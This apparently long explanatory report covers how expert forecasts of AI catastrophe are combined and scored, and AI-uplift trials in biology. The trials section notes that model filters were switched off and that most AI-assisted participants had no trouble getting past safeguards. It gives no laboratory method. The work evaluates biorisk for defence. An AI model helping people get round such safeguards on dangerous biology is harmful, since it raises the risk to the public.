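The choice of formula also determines which experts affect the result most. If the highest estimate rises from 20% to 40%, the mean rises to 9.3%, but the geometric mean of odds rises only to 1.6%. If the lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.5%. If a single expert answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds becomes zero, whatever the other estimates are.

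### What each formula assumes

Taking the mean of five experts' probabilities is correct if exactly one expert has the right estimate and nobody can tell which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of the five. This reasonably describes a panel divided between rival theories of how AI will develop.

The median and the geometric mean of odds suit a panel whose members share the same evidence and disagree only because of error. If a mistake is as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten, mistakes tend to cancel on a logarithmic scale. A plain mean would mostly reflect the largest overestimate.

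Some panels fit neither description well. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. They then looked for near-term questions that would divide them. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The mean of these figures is 10% and their geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, but neither average is close to what either group believed.

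Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue for extremising in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, partly because each forecaster may have evidence the others lack. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and three people each independently find a clue that is twice as likely to appear if the event is coming. Each will forecast 67%. Someone with all three clues would put the odds at 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. Averaging the three forecasts gives 67%, but multiplying the log-odds of that average by three gives 89%.

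The other reason is that errors near the ends of the scale can go only one way. Someone who should say 0.1% may mistakenly say 5% but can't say −5%, so the average forecast for a rare event tends to be too high.

For rare events, these two reasons support opposite adjustments. Suppose the starting probability is 1%, and each of three people independently finds a clue that is five times as likely if danger is coming as if it is not. Each will say 4.8%, but someone with all three clues would say 56%. Extremising away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 would lower the forecast from 4.8% to 1.1%. When experts have separate evidence, extremising should move the forecast away from the starting probability rather than from 50%.

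That makes a large difference to the panel of five. If everyone accepted 0.1% as the starting probability, a factor of 1.5 would give 4.6%, which is 30 times the extremised figure in the table. But there is no agreed starting probability for an AI catastrophe, so a publisher who extremises such a forecast adds an assumption that could outweigh the experts' judgements.

When experts divide 100% among several outcomes, the medians of their forecasts may not add up to 100%. If three experts give slow, moderate and rapid AI progress 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. The means always add up to 100%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports means for two questions of this type and medians for the rest. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) also reports means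 for questions with several outcomes. It publishes a second version of its experts' medians, adjusted for pessimism.

### Weighting experts by their record

All these formulas treat the experts as equally good. The classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, instead weights them by how well they answer test questions.

Each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, judging that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

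The analyst then calculates the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would deviate from that pattern at least as much. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001. A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. To get the same weight as the first expert, the overconfident expert would need an information score about 6,000 times as high, which doesn't happen in practice.

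For the panel of five, the weighted mean depends heavily on who did well on the seed questions. It is 0.8% if the weights are 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% from the lowest estimate to the highest, and 9.7% if the order of the weights is reversed.

The method works only to the extent that experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real question. For a volcano or a bridge, an analyst can write seed questions about the same physical processes as the real question. Seed questions about AI can cover next year's test scores or incident counts, but experts who predict those well may not be good at predicting catastrophe.

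### Letting the experts compare notes

Organisers can also try to improve the estimates before combining them, as Delphi studies do by having experts answer anonymously over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI's future from 2014 to 2024, and a newer version of the method that uses generative AI to help the group reach consensus. This version is meant to address two old complaints, that the rounds take too long and that experts drop out.

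In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research a question and give a private estimate. They then see everyone's answers, discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question, and give a second private estimate. The organisers average the second estimates rather than aiming for consensus. Discussion can reveal that two experts disagreed only because they read the word "catastrophe" differently.

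Suppose that after such a discussion the five estimates become 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 2% and 4%. The median is still 1% and the geometric mean of odds is still 1.3%, but the mean has fallen from 5.3% to 1.7%, so the choice of formula matters much less. The new mean is more trustworthy if the expert who had said 20% came down because of a good counterargument rather than embarrassment at being the outlier.

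### Experiments on accuracy

Much of the evidence on combining forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions were about geopolitical events, and most would be settled within months. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, compared methods using thousands of volunteers.

In one experiment, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to prediction markets, where they traded on outcomes, or to polls, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result, the team polls were more accurate than the markets.

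Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested extremising directly in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). They averaged the log-odds of the forecasts and multiplied the average by a factor estimated from data. This was more accurate than several widely used methods on 69 geopolitical questions, with forecasts from more than 1,300 people.

Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that had used the classical model. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Because that test favours performance weighting, they also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. A result at least that strong would occur only about once in a thousand times if the two methods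 were equally good.

The score in that comparison multiplies calibration by information, and the gain came from information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had only about three-quarters of their calibration score. Users of a catastrophe tracker might not want a narrower range if its calibration is worse.

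Taking the median of several forecasts is a simple way to limit the effect of careless answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares the mean and median of the same human forecasts by Brier score, where lower is better. For superforecasters, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123, a negligible difference. For members of the public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586, about 9% worse.

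Leaving out weak forecasters can help even more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. This is a fair test of selecting forecasters by skill only if the organisers picked the ten bots using different questions from the ones scored.

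### Do the results hold below 1%?

None of these experiments shows which formula is best for probabilities below 1%. If all 69 questions in the Satopää study had concerned events with a true probability of 1%, there would have been a 50% chance that none of the events occurred. That outcome would have favoured a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by only 1.9 to 1. The Brier score would have made the comparison even weaker, because it hardly distinguishes between such small probabilities. The experiments are good evidence for turning a forecast of 70% into 80%, but they don't justify turning 1.3% into 0.15%.

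At this end of the scale, the wording of the question may matter more than the formula. In a public survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described below, people who answered in odds put the risk of human extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader asked whether experts' estimates of AI risk might also depend on the format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, who had mostly thought about the risks before, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a thousandfold.

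The objection is fair, and organisers could easily test it by asking a random half of their panel for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two halves gave very different answers, the panel's estimate would depend more on the format than on the experts' knowledge.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* notes that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims. Proper scores such as the Brier score reward honest forecasts, but a forecaster can't receive that reward in 2026 for a forecast about an event that may happen in 2100.

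Reciprocal scoring compares each forecast with another group's forecast instead of the missing outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast. The organisers can pay the winners as soon as both groups have finished. If a forecaster expects the other group to reason carefully from the same evidence, their best guess of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

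Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), who proposed the method, tested it on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for predicting the outcomes themselves.

However, a forecaster with unusual information has a reason to hide it. Someone who believes the risk is 5%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, scores best by answering 1%. If both groups share a mistake, everyone scores well by repeating it. This is a bigger problem for AI catastrophe than for ordinary questions, on which the forecasters have had years of feedback.

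The same weakness affects a finding from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could be evidence that the risks are low, or it might mean only that people with common views find it easy to guess what others think.

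### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

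The arguments changed few minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Four of them concerned AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

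| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they are closely related, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models explains most of them. Each result alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

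The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

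The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. Although the participants deliberated for four months, their median was probably only slightly more accurate than the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules.

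The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants held no common view on those risks, so giving them more weight would have barely changed the tournament's long-run estimates. Performance weighting would do little for a tracker in the same situation. Short-run skill may still be useful for judging long-run risk, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and nobody knows the right answers for 2100.

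### LEAP's early results

The institute's LEAP project asks many questions with measurable answers, as well as questions settled by a later vote. It began in 2025 and surveys its panel, which had 339 experts that year, about once a month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that asking the same people repeatedly can help to separate real changes of mind from noise and to show which experts update most appropriately.

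Several of LEAP's forecasts already look too low.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
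| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

The task-length figure comes from METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. METR's update on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, more than doubled it. The new record already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, which was 3 hours. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours.

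The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the record would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. The experts' two medians imply that the record would only slightly more than double in the three or four years after 2026. A panel that had to explain how its forecasts fit together might have noticed this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median expert forecast of 14% on the programming test for 2026, and the result was 33%. A reader pointed out in the comments that the test set had 15 problems, so the forecast corresponds to two correct answers and the result to five. Luck could account for a good part of that difference, which makes the result less dramatic than it looks. Some forecasts were also much bolder than the median, with the top quarter of superforecasters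 forecasting at least 60% by 2030.

A surprise as large as the one on the mathematics question should happen with one in ten forecasts of 10%. The question's wording also makes the forecasts harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) explains that many of the lower forecasts were based on the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award. A forecaster who thought the question required an award could have expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 and still given a low probability for 2027.

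Wording also mattered in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, but someone who wanted to know whether governments would limit access to powerful AI would probably have counted it.

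The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about health, wealth and life satisfaction under different scenarios of AI progress in its tenth survey, run in June and July 2026 (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). These forecasts are difficult to score because many run to 2050 or 2100, and those that assume rapid AI progress can be scored only if progress is rapid.

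Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and had made five forecasts for it. For three of them, the outcome was within the stated range or on track to be, and the other two forecasts were far too low.

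These comparisons share a bias toward finding underestimates. If an expert forecasts that AI will reach a certain score by 2030, events can prove the forecast too low at any time, but nothing can prove it too high until 2030. Anyone who scores long-range forecasts early will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters are unbiased. This doesn't easily explain the size of the misses, four years early on FrontierMath, but it does make the number of misses weaker evidence than it seems. Questions about a fixed date that has passed don't have this problem.

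### A panel on the year 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts on a set of such questions. A survey asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and already interested in AI, to forecast where the field would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were a very different group from the XPT's superforecasters.

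| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI developers | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
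| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on several of the tests, including to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, which made some of the forecasts easier. Forecasters did worse on real-world effects, where they had less data to extrapolate. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to grow far more than it did.

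The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk ratings, which are the closest thing in the survey to a danger indicator. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. The three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but there is no sign in them that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting danger.

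People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate short-run forecasts. In the XPT, too, neither side of the long-run debate was more accurate in the short run.

### How far apart two panels can be

LEAP's ninth survey shows how much the choice of panel and question can matter. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The forecast chance of such an event by 2031 was no more than 25%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030, the median was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Nobody has tested the formulas on probabilities as low as these two.

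The experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were much more pessimistic than LEAP's. They gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more, and the study's examples of catastrophe are at least as severe as LEAP's event. The wording could explain some of the gap, since LEAP's question covers a single event and losses could also build up gradually. But the two panels can't both be well calibrated unless the Delphi risks overlap heavily or the Delphi experts were describing something quite different.

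Because of this gap, if no event on LEAP's scale has occurred by 2031, the Delphi panel will look much too pessimistic, but an outsider will have only weak evidence that LEAP's forecast was accurate.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging cancels errors only if the forecasters make different ones. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the error variance of the mean of n forecasts is

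σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With independent errors (r = 0), ten forecasters reduce the error variance by 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reduce it by 45%, and a panel of 339 reduces it by just under 50%. The rest is shared error, which adding forecasters cannot remove. Shared error explains how the XPT's median could be more accurate than the individual participants but no more accurate than an extended trend. If most participants expect progress to slow down, the median forecast will also show a slowdown.

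Disagreement within a panel is therefore a poor measure of how wrong its median could be. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's stated uncertainty. Their combined distributions include both, which is better than publishing a median alone. But if all the experts share a mistaken assumption, even the combined distribution will be too narrow.

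Adding panel members who think differently would help more than adding more of the same kind, and AI systems might be good candidates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the median superforecaster. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which weakens the comparison.

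Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, as Todd notes, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems.

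## A laboratory trial of one danger signal: AI help with biology

Nobody can yet tell how accurate a panel's forecast of catastrophe is. But if experts say that a particular AI ability would raise the risk, researchers can check whether AI has that ability and whether it helps people do what the experts feared. They have done both for one signal, a score on a virology test.

### A threshold on a virology test

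In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. The survey thus used a test score as a capability threshold and measured how much more danger experts would expect if AI crossed it.

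The median respondent expected AI to cross this threshold after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, compared the model with the best of five teams of virologists.

A forecaster who gave both of the median expert's figures must have put the probability of an early crossing at 20% or less, because that probability times 1.5% can't exceed the overall risk of 0.3%. Once the threshold was crossed, that forecaster should have raised the estimate to 1.5% unless something else had changed. Yet the median was still 0.3% when the institute questioned a second panel of 77 people, some months after o3's result. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this second survey in *How Well Did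 Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Its question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

The difference in the two panels' members may be the whole explanation, but safeguards may also have played a part. The first panel's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. By the time of the second survey, at least one developer, Anthropic, had applied stronger biological safeguards.

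The 1.5% may also not measure the effect of the test score alone. The survey asked people who expected the score after 2030 to suppose that AI reached it by early 2026. They would have had to imagine much faster AI progress in general, which may have raised their estimates. Oddly, the test score also led to a higher estimate than the influenza scenario, which is far closer to an actual attack. The experts seem to have assumed that an AI model able to answer the questions would also enable untrained people to do the work.

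### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a US non-profit, tested that assumption between June and August 2025. It randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off.

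Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus that can't reproduce by itself. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The table combines that result with the rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

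| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the core tasks. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

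Most of the other results favoured AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. It also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet-only group grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

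These results are weaker than they look. The steps within a task follow one another, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead, and leading on 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 independent successes would be. The significant result for growing cells leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it is one of many comparisons. The researchers decided on the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished. The evidence suggests that AI probably gave a modest benefit and almost certainly not a fivefold one.

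The trial also supports Jackson and colleagues' warning against treating the steps of an attack as independent. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at the two had been independent, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet-only group would have managed both. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, because the same able people tended to succeed at both. Assuming independence would have put the wrong group ahead and underestimated the internet-only group's success rate threefold.

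### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the second panel predicted them. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of core-task completion | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated both the novices and AI. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have completed the core tasks on average, and the chance of four or fewer doing so would have been roughly one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been about 0.4%.

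The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, experts did better than superforecasters at predicting AI test scores. The ranking here is uncertain because the groups were small and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. It also depends on the measure, since the virologists were arguably closer on AI's relative effect. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double, and AI made no clear difference. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what beginners can do in a laboratory, with or without AI.

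Three months after the first survey, 65 members of the panel learned the results and again estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change was reasonable, because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and the trial tested neither. The panel had also estimated the risk under different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The panel therefore thought a tenfold rise in novices' success would raise the risk only about fourfold. People who had expected 27% and learned that the answer was 5% might have been expected to cut their risk estimates by about half, which is fairly close to the one-third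 fall in the median.

If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, that will barely help to show whether 0.2% is closer to the truth than 0.3%, since it will favour the lower figure by only 1.001 to 1. The difference is also small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. That range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

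### The same generation of models on computer-based tasks

A study of tasks done at a computer had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. As in Active Site's trial, participants could use only the internet in one condition, while in the other they could also use leading models from mid-2025, including o3. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked on longer tasks in only one condition.

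Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase to roughly three and a half times the original level. The odds ratio for the core tasks in Active Site's trial is about 0.8, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0, so the two intervals barely overlap.

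On the Virology Capabilities Test, which the first panel had treated as a sign of danger, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without AI 5%, and experts 22%. AI therefore helped novices answer the test's questions, but in Active Site's laboratory, similar people using similar models were no more likely to finish the work than those without AI. The assumption behind the 1.5% seems to have failed at the last step, between knowing the answer and carrying out the procedure.

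Differences between the participants could explain part of the contrast. Some people in the computer-based study had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of AI than the undergraduates did. The computer-based results also varied by task. On one long virology task, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help on the other tasks was in finding the right information.

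Less reassuringly, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The first panel assumed in its 0.4% estimate that AI companies would have protected their models against this.

### How much the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to answer its main question. They had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would require roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many.

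This objection weakens conclusions about the relative effect of AI much more than conclusions about the success rate itself. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 13%. The trial shows that, with AI in mid-2025, fewer novices could do this work in eight weeks than the quarter the panel had expected, but it can't show that AI was useless.

Another objection is that the participants used AI badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of an experiment. On many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, AI models did better alone than novices did with their help, so people can fail to get the best out of a model. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, thinks such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, because users take time to learn and other companies take months to build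 tools around a new model. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and everyone had four hours of training in using it.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real project. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process, and the DNA task was simplified. Both groups had these advantages, which probably raised both success rates, but the effect on the ratio between them is unclear.

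The choice of novices is a more serious limitation. Hong and colleagues point out that novices often can't tell when a model is wrong. A trained biologist can discard bad advice and ask better questions. Trained people also start much closer to being able to do harm, so a small improvement might matter more for them, though they have less to learn. Active Site's trial provides no evidence on whether AI help adds more danger in trained hands than in novice ones. According to the METR post, trials with expert teams would be substantially harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

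### Whether newer models change the verdict

The models in the trial are more than a year old. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, but researchers have re-examined the original records to study why AI helped so little.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the AI group's conversations and notebooks. The analysis looked at how participants chose materials and a method for the DNA task, a part that needs no manual skill. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggested that most of them had failed at the hands-on lab work.

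But the notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a success rate of 41% rather than 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

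This weakens the case that a lack of manual skill held novices back, but it doesn't show how a new trial would turn out. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task, or 32% of the AI group. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. Only 18% of the group succeeded at producing the virus, so better advice on DNA assembly alone could not have raised the share completing all the core tasks above 18%, short of the 27% that forecasters expected.

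Other evidence also points to more danger than the trial's main result suggests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarises the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result concerns planning, so it agrees with the computer-based study. The second would show uplift only if similar people without AI did worse. Even without AI, more than half of the internet-only group in Active Site's trial grew cells, a task many had thought required personal instruction.

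That unexpected success supports an argument by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily learn from a text. Drawing on some 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Active Site's results support this for growing cells but not for the whole sequence, which more than nine in ten participants failed to complete.

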